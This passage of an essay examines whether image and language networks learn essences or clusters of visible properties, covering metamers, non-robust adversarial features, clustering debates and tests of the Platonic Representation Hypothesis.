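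The metamers are more troubling than the unrecognisable images that classifiers label with high confidence. Those images raise a class score, often further than photographs do, so exaggeration could explain them. But the metamer of a bear produces the same activations as an ordinary photograph of a bear, and it was made without an image prior that could have distorted it. When Feather and colleagues added a prior that favoured smooth images, people recognised more of the metamers, but still far fewer than photographs.

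Part of the explanation is that an image for AlexNet contains 154,587 numbers, while one of the network's late layers has only 4,096. So there are at least 150,491 independent directions in which we can change an image very slightly with almost no effect on that layer. Many different images must therefore share each representation. Most possible images look like noise, so it is not surprising that some of the images that share a bear's representation look like noise too.

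The network can give this noise the same representation as the photograph of the bear without having learned that bears look like noise. It can still be very accurate on photographs, where this kind of noise never appears. Like AlexNet with its starfish, it has learned to tell bears from the other things in photographs, not to rule out every other image. Its "idea" of a bear is therefore less like a description than a person's is. This is the disjunction problem again, because the photographs don't determine whether the late representation stands for bears or for bears and certain patches of noise.

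The patches of noise also differ from network to network. Other networks mostly failed to recognise a standard network's late metamers, and those they did recognise tended to be the ones that people recognised. Feather and colleagues concluded that each network has its own blind spots. Individual people might have them too, but nobody can measure a brain's activations in enough detail to make the equivalent images. *MAME* instead uses feedback from people to explore metamers.

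Work from 2025 confirms the main result but also limits it. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) also found late metamers of single networks unrecognisable. But it found that optimising one image for several networks, switching between them every few steps, could produce a natural and recognisable result. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a different kind of search for images that a late layer treats as equivalent. Its images were further from the original photograph than metamers were, yet other networks classified them much more accurately. So the set of images that a network treats as a bear includes recognisable ones, and which ones we find depends on how we search. Neither a single noisy metamer nor a single attractive visualisation is therefore enough to show the network's concept.

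### Patterns too faint to see

Some of what looks like noise may be useful evidence. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that photographs contain patterns that predict the category well but that people cannot make sense of. They called these *non-robust features*, because a tiny change to the image can destroy or reverse them. In outline, their main experiment went like this:

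1. Take a photograph of a dog, and alter it very slightly so that a classifier calls it a cat.

2. Label the altered image "cat", although people still see a dog.

3. Do the same throughout the training set, choosing the new labels at random, so that what people see in an image says nothing about its label.

4. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on ordinary photographs.

The new network classified ordinary photographs well, even though it had never seen a correctly labelled cat. The faint patterns it learned from the altered dogs must therefore also occur in photographs of cats. According to *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), networks could learn these patterns even when the visible features pointed to the wrong label.

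A pattern can be too faint to see and still be reliable. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 255, and 10,000 pixels vary randomly and independently by about 20 levels from photograph to photograph. In dogs, half of these pixels are on average one level brighter than in cats, and the other half one level darker. Nobody could see this, but we can add up each pixel's difference from the cat average, counting brighter as positive in the first half and darker as positive in the second. Cats then average 0, dogs average 10,000, and the sum varies by only about 20 × √10,000 = 2,000. If we call everything above 5,000 a dog, we will be wrong about 0.6% of the time. And if someone shifts each of these pixels in an average cat photograph by one level in the dog direction, it will score like an average dog.

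A class visualisation would probably not reveal this pattern. Without an image prior, the pattern would look like static, and we would mistake it for a fault of the method. A prior that favours smooth images would remove it. The constraints that make pictures readable therefore also hide the kind of evidence that Ilyas and colleagues found. Feather and colleagues similarly object that priors mask how far a network's representations differ from ours.

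This would help explain why different networks often make the same strange mistakes. Jeff Clune, who helped make the unrecognisable high-confidence images, told Nautilus in 2015 that networks "all kind of agree what a school bus looks like", and that this includes things no person would call a school bus. If the networks learned the same faint patterns from similar photographs, we should expect them to agree. The metamers are different, since other networks usually don't recognise them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* draws a similar distinction among adversarial examples. Some use predictive patterns in the data, while others exploit only blind spots in one particular network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) challenges the original claim more directly.

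### Are the faint patterns about cats?

Even a predictive pattern might have nothing to do with cats. A faint pattern might come from the fine texture of fur, or from the way a popular website compresses its photographs of cats. Either could improve accuracy on new photographs from the same source, just as the copyright tags did for horses. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), Buckner argues that we need a theory of artefacts to tell such cases apart. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that some non-robust features are closely tied to patterns that people find meaningful, while others are artefacts of the collection of photographs.

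Testing the network on photographs from new cameras and sources would help to separate artefacts from patterns that come from the cats themselves. A trace of fur should still predict cats in the new photographs, but a trace of one website's software should not. The fact that people can't see a pattern is a poor reason to call it an artefact, since they can't see a cat's genes in a photograph either.

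Buckner also asks whether we would use these features in our own categories if we could see them. We would probably use fur, at least as evidence, but probably not compression. People may also be better at seeing such patterns than we tend to assume. In an experiment Buckner describes, people guessed the labels that computers would give to adversarial images, and did much better than chance on most of them.

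### Dogs from adversarially trained networks

We can train a network not to rely on faint patterns. In *adversarial training*, we search at each step for small changes to the photographs that would make the network wrong, then train it to give the correct label anyway. In the calculation above, changes of one brightness level per pixel could make cats score like dogs and vice versa. A network that relied on the faint pattern would be wrong about almost every changed photograph, so training would push it towards features that changes this small cannot reverse, such as the shape of the ears.

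Pictures made from these networks look much more like things. Evans reproduces some by Shibani Santurkar and colleagues, from a network trained on a version of ImageNet with broad classes, including a single class for dogs. The picture for that class is recognisably a dog. Logan Engstrom and colleagues used such a network to add stripes or insect legs to photographs of animals by increasing the activation of single units. Santurkar's dog picture began as a random image drawn from a bell curve fitted to the training photographs, so a little of the result came directly from those photographs. But the method relied much less on an image prior than a learned generator does.

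The people who train these networks decide which changes the network must ignore, and they choose changes that people hardly notice. Training therefore builds in a preference for features that people can see, so the pictures need not mean that these networks understand dogs better. Engstrom and colleagues describe robustness as a prior in the title of their 2019 paper. This prior is in the network rather than in the method that makes the picture. Buckner reports that when Ilyas and colleagues removed the non-robust features from the training data, networks became harder to fool but less accurate on natural photographs. If accuracy measures how well a network grasps a category, these networks grasp it slightly less well.

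Feather and colleagues found that metamers from adversarially trained networks were easier to recognise, both for people and for other networks. This suggests that adversarial training does not just favour what people see, but also seems to remove some of a network's peculiar blind spots. Training with random changes of the same size did not have this effect. The amount of robustness did not explain it either, since two networks that were equally hard to fool could differ greatly in how recognisable their metamers were. Metamers from the late layers of adversarially trained networks were still harder to recognise than photographs.

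In the 2023 experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues, people predicted activations better from the optimised images of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than from those of the standard version. Real photographs helped them even more.

Both interpretations are partly true. An adversarially trained network relies less on its own quirks, and the features it still uses are closer to the ones people use. That makes its picture of a dog easier to read, but it doesn't make the features in the picture any more essential to dogs. If arms are good evidence of dumbbells in the training photographs, for example, adversarial training gives the network no reason to ignore them, because changing every pixel by one brightness level won't hide something as large as an arm. The training might only make the picture of the arm clearer.

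## Is there a good argument that networks find essences?

An accurate classifier has learned something about dogs, even if its pictures of them are hard to interpret. Some people take this accuracy as evidence for essences. Others look for evidence in systems that learn without labels, or in similarities between networks trained on quite different data. These arguments don't rely on pictures, so the problems with feature visualisation don't count against them.

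### The argument from success

Šekrst and Skansi set out the argument from success in order to reject it. They trace it to Descartes, who asked whether the categories in his mind had any validity outside it. In outline:

1. Machines can learn to sort things into the categories that people use.

2. So those categories do not exist only in human minds.

3. The machines learn them from data about the world.

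4. So the categories must be in the data, as essential properties that the machines extract.

Some researchers have described pattern recognition as a search for essences. According to Šekrst and Skansi, Marcello Pelillo wrote in 2013 that features are essential properties, and that a pattern-recognition algorithm is meant to discern "the essences of a category". He quoted Satosi Watanabe, who wrote in 1985 that the field tacitly assumes an Aristotelian world, in which objects have some passing, accidental properties and others that are fixed or change very slowly. Watanabe thought some of the lasting properties determine an object's class.

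Pelillo also criticized this approach for treating each object in isolation and ignoring its relations and context. He and Teresa Scantamburlo listed cases where good features are hard to find. For example, experts cannot easily describe proteins by a list of features, and images contain too many numbers.

Robert Duin's alternative is the *dissimilarity representation*, which describes an object by how much it differs from some reference objects. If these are a beagle, a cat and a fire engine, a terrier might be (2, 5, 30) and a Siamese cat (6, 1, 30). We can sort new animals by these numbers without listing what makes a dog a dog. Someone still has to choose the reference objects and a way of measuring difference, and comparing outlines would give different numbers from comparing colours. Dogs may differ so little from each other *because* they share an essence, as an essentialist can reply,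 but the method's success doesn't show this.

### Do networks learn our categories?

Step 1 is already controversial, because a network can label dogs correctly without having the concept that people express with the word "dog". Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, call it a misconception that networks accidentally learn human concepts. They give three reasons:

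- Some training methods discourage a network from storing a concept in one place. *Dropout*, for example, switches off random units during training, so the network has to spread information over many units.

- Some units in a bird classifier respond to wings, but removing one of them hardly changes the classifier's answers. The unit therefore doesn't do the work that the concept of a wing does for a person.

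- People share concepts partly because they have to communicate, and they use the same concepts for many tasks. A classifier has one task and can often use a shortcut.

They add that a picture from feature visualisation can contain a wing-like shape without representing wings. Such pictures depend heavily on the image the optimisation started from, and they may contain other small shapes that viewers overlook.

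The points about dropout and removed units count against concepts stored in single units, but a network could still store the concept of a wing as a pattern across many units. The point about communication is strong against an ImageNet classifier but weaker against a language model, which learns from text people wrote for each other. But Freiesleben and König are right that good performance doesn't establish shared concepts. Accuracy shows only that a network sorts certain photographs as we do, and it may do so using different features. The system that recognised horses very accurately relied on copyright tags.

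### Are the essences in the labels?

Šekrst and Skansi mainly object to step 4. They argue that it could hold at most for supervised learning, where anything that looks like an essence comes from the labels people supply and need not match anything in nature. They say much the same about learning without labels, because people still interpret the clusters.

They also observe that systems that choose their own features often pick ones philosophers would call accidental, so "accidentalism" might be a better name for this than essentialism. They deny that machine learning's success is substantial evidence for essences.

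The argument from labels explains where the categories' names come from, but not why some categories are much easier to learn than others. Suppose we label 10,000 photographs by rolling a ten-sided die. A large enough network can memorise all the labels, but if we label new photographs the same way, it will be right about 10% of the time, however long we train it. The die labels are just as man-made as "cat" and "dog". The ordinary ImageNet classifier in Geirhos's experiment was right 69.1% of the time with 1,000 classes, where guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. People choose the labels, but how well a network predicts them for photographs it has never seen depends on what the photographs have in common. Some groupings, such as that of the dog breeds in AlexNet's mistakes, don't come from the labels.

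However, a category can be easy to learn without having an essence. If we gave dogs and fire engines a single label, a network that can recognise each of them could learn the combined class almost as well, even though nobody thinks they share an essence. The labels decide what counts as one category in this case, as Šekrst and Skansi say, but they don't erase the difference between dogs and fire engines. When Yang and colleagues gave pairs of categories a common label, they could still recover the original categories from the network's representations.

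Accurate classification doesn't require a shared property either. In the blegg example, the best rule classifies 97.2% of objects correctly, though no visible property belongs to every blegg. And if Kripke and Putnam are right, water and XYZ differ in essence, yet no classifier could learn from photographs to tell them apart. So success with new photographs is good evidence of a regularity in the photographs, which may or may not come from an essence.

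### Learning without labels

We could try to avoid the problem by using *unsupervised learning*, in which an algorithm looks for structure in unlabelled data. The philosopher David Watson argued in 2023 that this is how we find out about kinds and essences. According to Mollema (2024), in *Responding to the Watson-Sterkenburg debate on clustering algorithms and natural kinds*, Watson's main claims are that we learn to identify natural kinds by clustering and essential properties by abstraction, or by processes very much like these.

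Clustering algorithms divide data into groups. One of the simplest, *k-means*, works like this:

1. Choose the number of groups, k, and place k centres among the data points.

2. Assign each point to the nearest centre.

3. Move each centre to the average of its points.

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the groups stop changing.

A cluster's centre is only an average, so it is more like one of Galton's composites than the Platonic ideal Watson compared it to. If we run the algorithm on data about cats and dogs, it might separate cats from dogs when there are two groups, and two breeds of each when there are four. Watson accepted both results as correct answers to different questions.

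Abstraction algorithms look for a simpler description of the data. In an *autoencoder*, one network compresses an image into a short list of numbers and another rebuilds the image from the list. Training makes the rebuilt image as close as possible to the original, so the list has to keep the information that matters most for rebuilding it.

Watson's argument relies on functionalism, the view that a mental process is defined by what it does, whether a brain or a computer carries it out. People divide what they see into lasting things with names, and Watson thought that any process that does this must be a form of clustering, or close to it. He also liked that writing an algorithm requires us to state exactly what we mean by "similar", which he hoped would clarify debates about essence.

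But Watson refused to *define* natural kinds as whatever clustering would find under ideal conditions, or essential properties as whatever abstraction would find. An algorithm can only find what it can compute in a finite number of steps, and he saw no reason to assume that every kind or essence is computable. Mollema points out that some philosophers think everything in physical reality is computable in principle. Even if they are right, this would only mean that an algorithm could find the essences, not that being found by one makes them essences.

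The claim about abstraction is the more doubtful of the two. If we train an autoencoder only on photographs of dogs, the list for each photograph has to record whether the dog is brown or white, sitting or running, on grass or on carpet. It doesn't have to record that there is a dog, because every photograph has one, and the network that rebuilds the images can store this in its own parameters. So the short description of a dog would consist mostly of accidental properties. The rebuilding network's parameters would contain what the photographs have in common, but if every dog wore a collar, they would contain the collar too. An autoencoder can separate what varies in the photographs from what doesn't, but this doesn't identify the essential properties, which are the ones that *couldn't* vary.

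### What counts as a good clustering?

In *Commentary on David Watson, "On the Philosophy of Unsupervised Learning"*, Sterkenburg (2023) replied to the claim about clustering. He objected that clustering algorithms lack the clear criteria and guarantees of supervised learning, where we can check an algorithm's answers against the correct labels and have theorems about when to expect success. According to Mollema, he also argued that the most important step is deciding how to measure the distance between two things, which somebody does before the algorithm starts.

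An example with four animals shows how much this decision matters. The figures are invented.

| Animal | Weight | Snout, as share of skull length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Terrier | 7 kg | 50% |
| Great Dane | 60 kg | 54% |
| House cat | 4 kg | 30% |
| Leopard | 50 kg | 34% |

With k = 2, k-means looks for the two groups that give the smallest total squared distance between the animals and their group's average. If we enter the weights in kilograms and the snouts in percentage points, the total is about 455 when the groups are small and large animals, and about 2,479 when they are dogs and cats. The best grouping therefore puts the terrier with the house cat. If we enter the same weights in tonnes, the totals become 400 and 16, so the best grouping is dogs and cats. A common compromise is to rescale both measurements to have the same spread, which gives totals of 3.9 and 4.1, nearly a tie.

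Sterkenburg also cited a proof that there can be no ideal clustering algorithm. The best-known proof of this kind is by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg, who in 2002 listed three things we might want from a method that works only from distances:

- Multiplying all the distances by the same number, as when we change from centimetres to inches, never changes the groups.

- Every possible grouping is the result for some set of distances.

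- Moving the members of each group closer together and the groups further apart leaves the groups the same.

Kleinberg proved that no method can have all three properties, but there are methods with any two of them, and the missing property may not matter. For example, a method that always returns two groups can't produce every possible grouping, but that hardly matters to someone who wants two groups. The choice of distance is the more serious problem, because people might choose the units that give the groups they already believe in.

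Watson replied that decisions about distance are part of the algorithm. He argued that supervised algorithms depend on similar decisions, and that if we excluded them all, little would be left of the idea of an algorithm. In his restated claim, clustering, or something very much like it, is essential to any effort to identify natural kinds. He proposed judging success by stability and generalisation, meaning that we should get the same groups from different samples of the data and find them again in new data.

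These tests are useful, but they cannot show whether a cluster exists in the world or only in the photographs. Horse photographs with a copyright tag would probably form a stable group in any large sample of that collection, and in new photographs from the same source. Conditional independence, which Davis and Wentworth treat as the mark of a real cluster, has the same limitation.

Mollema thinks Sterkenburg is too severe, because whether a grouping is a natural kind is an empirical question, and an imperfect algorithm can still help scientists answer it. But Mollema also finds Watson's claim too broad, because almost anything might count as "something very much like" clustering. Mollema adds that people use the word "water" for many liquids that contain a lot besides H₂O, so they can't have arrived at the word by clustering things according to their chemistry. Mollema would therefore drop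 the word "natural" and say only that people may identify *kinds* by clustering.

This revision seems right, but it leaves a claim close to the cluster view. Watson's original claim was already cautious about essences, and the revised one gives essentialism no support.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

A more ambitious argument is based on comparing networks with one another. If networks with different designs, training methods and data end up with similar representations, perhaps they have all found the same thing in the world. Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things. In this analogy, photographs and text are the shadows, and networks supposedly recover more and more of the things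 that cast them.

To compare a vision model with a language model, they used pictures from Wikipedia and their captions:

1. For each picture, find the ten other pictures whose representations in the vision model are closest to its own.

2. For its caption, find the ten other captions whose representations in the language model are closest.

3. Count how many of the ten captions belong to the ten pictures, and divide by ten.

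4. Average the result over all the pictures.

The score is 1 if the neighbours are always the same in both models. With 1,024 pictures, unrelated models would score about 0.01. Language models that were better at predicting text scored higher with the vision models. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks resembled each other more.

However, the best match between a language model and a vision model scored only about 0.16, so on average the two models shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether this is strong alignment with some noise or weak alignment with a lot left to explain.

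They suggested three causes of convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves less room for networks to differ. Larger networks are more likely to get close to the best representation, if there is one. Networks also tend to find simple solutions, and this tendency may grow stronger with size.

The hypothesis also counts against the idea that learned categories come only from labels. Huh and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Yamini Bansal and colleagues found that vision models trained without labels align closely with models trained with labels.

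### Is the shared model Platonic?

Huh and colleagues gave one exact version of what the networks might be converging on. They considered *contrastive* learning, in which a network learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs that don't. Under idealised assumptions, the similarity between the network's representations of two things, a and b, approaches

K(a, b) = ln[P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))],

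give or take a constant. P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together, and P(a) and P(b) are the probabilities of each.

In the dumbbell example, suppose that 1 scene in 1,000 contains a dumbbell, 5% of scenes contain an arm, and 80% of scenes with dumbbells contain an arm. Then P(a, b) is 0.0008 and P(a) · P(b) is 0.00005. The ratio is 16, so K is about 2.8, whereas it would be 0 if arms were no more common with dumbbells than elsewhere. The ideal representation would therefore place dumbbells close to arms. Despite its name, this version of the hypothesis is about which things occur together, and on the cluster view, categories consist of such co-occurrences.

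The derivation also assumes that each event in the world produces exactly one observation, and that no two events produce the same one. Photographs don't meet this condition, since water and XYZ can look identical. Huh and colleagues acknowledge the general problem. For instance, touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour, and a belief in freedom of speech is hard to express in a picture.

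"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives colour as its best illustration. It calculates how similar colours are from how often they occur near each other in photographs, and does the same with colour words in language models. Both results roughly match the way people see colours. This is good evidence that different data can contain the same structure. But a colour's place in that structure is a set of relations to other colours, which can be calculated without finding the essence of red.

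Some readers have taken the name more literally. In the blog post *On The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gyges defends a version in which each thing has exactly one correct representation, its "form". Gyges reports that one of the original researchers did not mean to advocate "wholesale, unelaborated Platonism". Even Gyges's forms differ from Plato's, since each can exist only as part of a representation of many things. As support, Gyges describes a 2025 experiment in which Rishi Jha and colleagues translated between the representations of different text models without matched examples. The result is impressive, but models that learn from similar text could have similar representations for that reason alone.

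*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but calls the Platonic interpretation unmotivated. In Huh's model, reality is a sequence of events, which is not a representation and so not something representations could turn into. Huh and his colleagues could reply that networks converge on the best representation *of* the events, but they would need to explain what makes one representation the best.

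### What later tests found

Gröger, Wen and Brbić's *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) gives two reasons why larger networks could appear to converge when they don't. Larger networks represent each input with a longer list of numbers, and some measures of similarity rise with the length of the list even for unrelated data. Larger networks also tend to have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match between any layer of one network and any layer of the other. A network with 24 layers and one with 32 have 768 such pairs, so one pair may match well by luck.

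To correct for this, they shuffled the data many times so that captions no longer matched their pictures, and recalculated the scores each time. They counted only the similarity that exceeded nearly all of the shuffled scores. The apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of the data largely disappeared. Which items were neighbours still matched across models more than chance would predict, but how far apart the neighbours were did not.

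The effect of this correction depends on how researchers prepare the data. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reports that the correction turned a rising trend (0.68) into a falling one (−0.85) for one family of language models. With the preparation that Huh's group used, though, the trend with model size kept its direction, so it is still unclear whether the overall arrangement converges. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that better performance goes with greater similarity only when researchers measure similarity by shared neighbours.

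Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, also questioned the comparison of nearest neighbours. Among only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be a vaguely similar vehicle because there is nothing closer. With millions of pictures, a vision model may find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car in a different pose. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million pictures, the score for ten neighbours between vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008, which is still far above chance. But pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 in collections of a million or more.

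When Koepke and colleagues instead set the number of neighbours to 1% of the collection, so that it grew as the collection did, agreement between pictures and text stayed stable. They concluded that image and text models share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Longer captions improved agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the captions doesn't explain the whole difference. They compared the models to animals with different *Umwelten*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word for the world as a particular species perceives it.

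One of their other results is less clear-cut. On ImageNet, they compared how two models rank the distances between images. Within a single class, a vision model and a language model agreed 77–85% as much as two vision models did. Between the averages of different classes, the figure was about 84% (0.79, against at least 0.94 for two vision models). By this measure, vision and language models disagree about categories roughly as much as about details within them. The falling scores in larger collections are better evidence that what the models share is coarse.

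Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models and found that recent ones don't continue the upward trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) found that the correlation between language models' general knowledge and their alignment with a vision model depends on the captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation was 0.66 with detailed captions written by people, still 0.59 when those captions were shortened to a tenth of their length, and 0.46 with Wikipedia's noisier captions. Skill at mathematical problems did not correlate significantly with alignment.

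With good captions, vision and language models scored above 0.3, up from 0.16 in 2024. Two models of the same kind scored about 0.5. But Herbst and colleagues also used 1,024 pictures at a time, so their scores mostly measure coarse agreement too.

### What do the networks agree about?

An essentialist can accept that models disagree about details. If dogs have an essence, it doesn't include pose or colour, so a vision model and a language model could arrange dogs differently and still both have found what makes them dogs. Essentialism predicts only that the models will agree on broad distinctions. But the cluster view predicts this too, because dogs and fire engines differ in so many ways that almost any useful representation will separate them.

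Shared data would also produce coarse agreement, which Koepke and colleagues say they would expect from models trained on the same internet. Gyges finds this explanation unlikely because the vision model may never have seen a label or a caption. But people took the photographs, and they usually photograph a dumbbell while somebody is lifting it, just as people who write about dumbbells usually write about lifting them. A vision model and a language model could then both associate dumbbells with arms, even though most dumbbells are on racks.

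The networks may also be alike because of how people build them. Huh and colleagues mention that researchers prefer systems that behave like people and designs that suit the available hardware. They also cite evidence that networks resemble brains, which counts slightly against this explanation because brains have a different construction and history. Comparing networks with learning systems of a very different design would be a better test.

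Settling the question will take more than further measurements of similarity. Landau and Keren suggest looking at what a system does with a representation during a task. We could also change the data, training one model on photographs that automatic cameras take at random times and another on books written before photography. If they aligned as well as current models do, shared sources and photographers' habits would be a poor explanation for the alignment. We could also add a false regularity to both sets of data, such as a red cushion under every dog. If this made the models align better, we would know that alignment can increase without either model learning anything true about dogs.

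To tell whether a network has found essences or clusters of visible properties, we need test cases whose looks are misleading. The thylacine looked like a dog but was more closely related to kangaroos. If descent makes an animal what it is, and vision models are converging on essences, better vision models should place the thylacine further from dogs and closer to kangaroos. If the models are learning clusters of visible properties, they should keep it near dogs, except where a visible detail such as the pouch reveals the relationship. A language model might well group it with kangaroos, but only because its training data included the work of zoologists who had examined the animal's anatomy.
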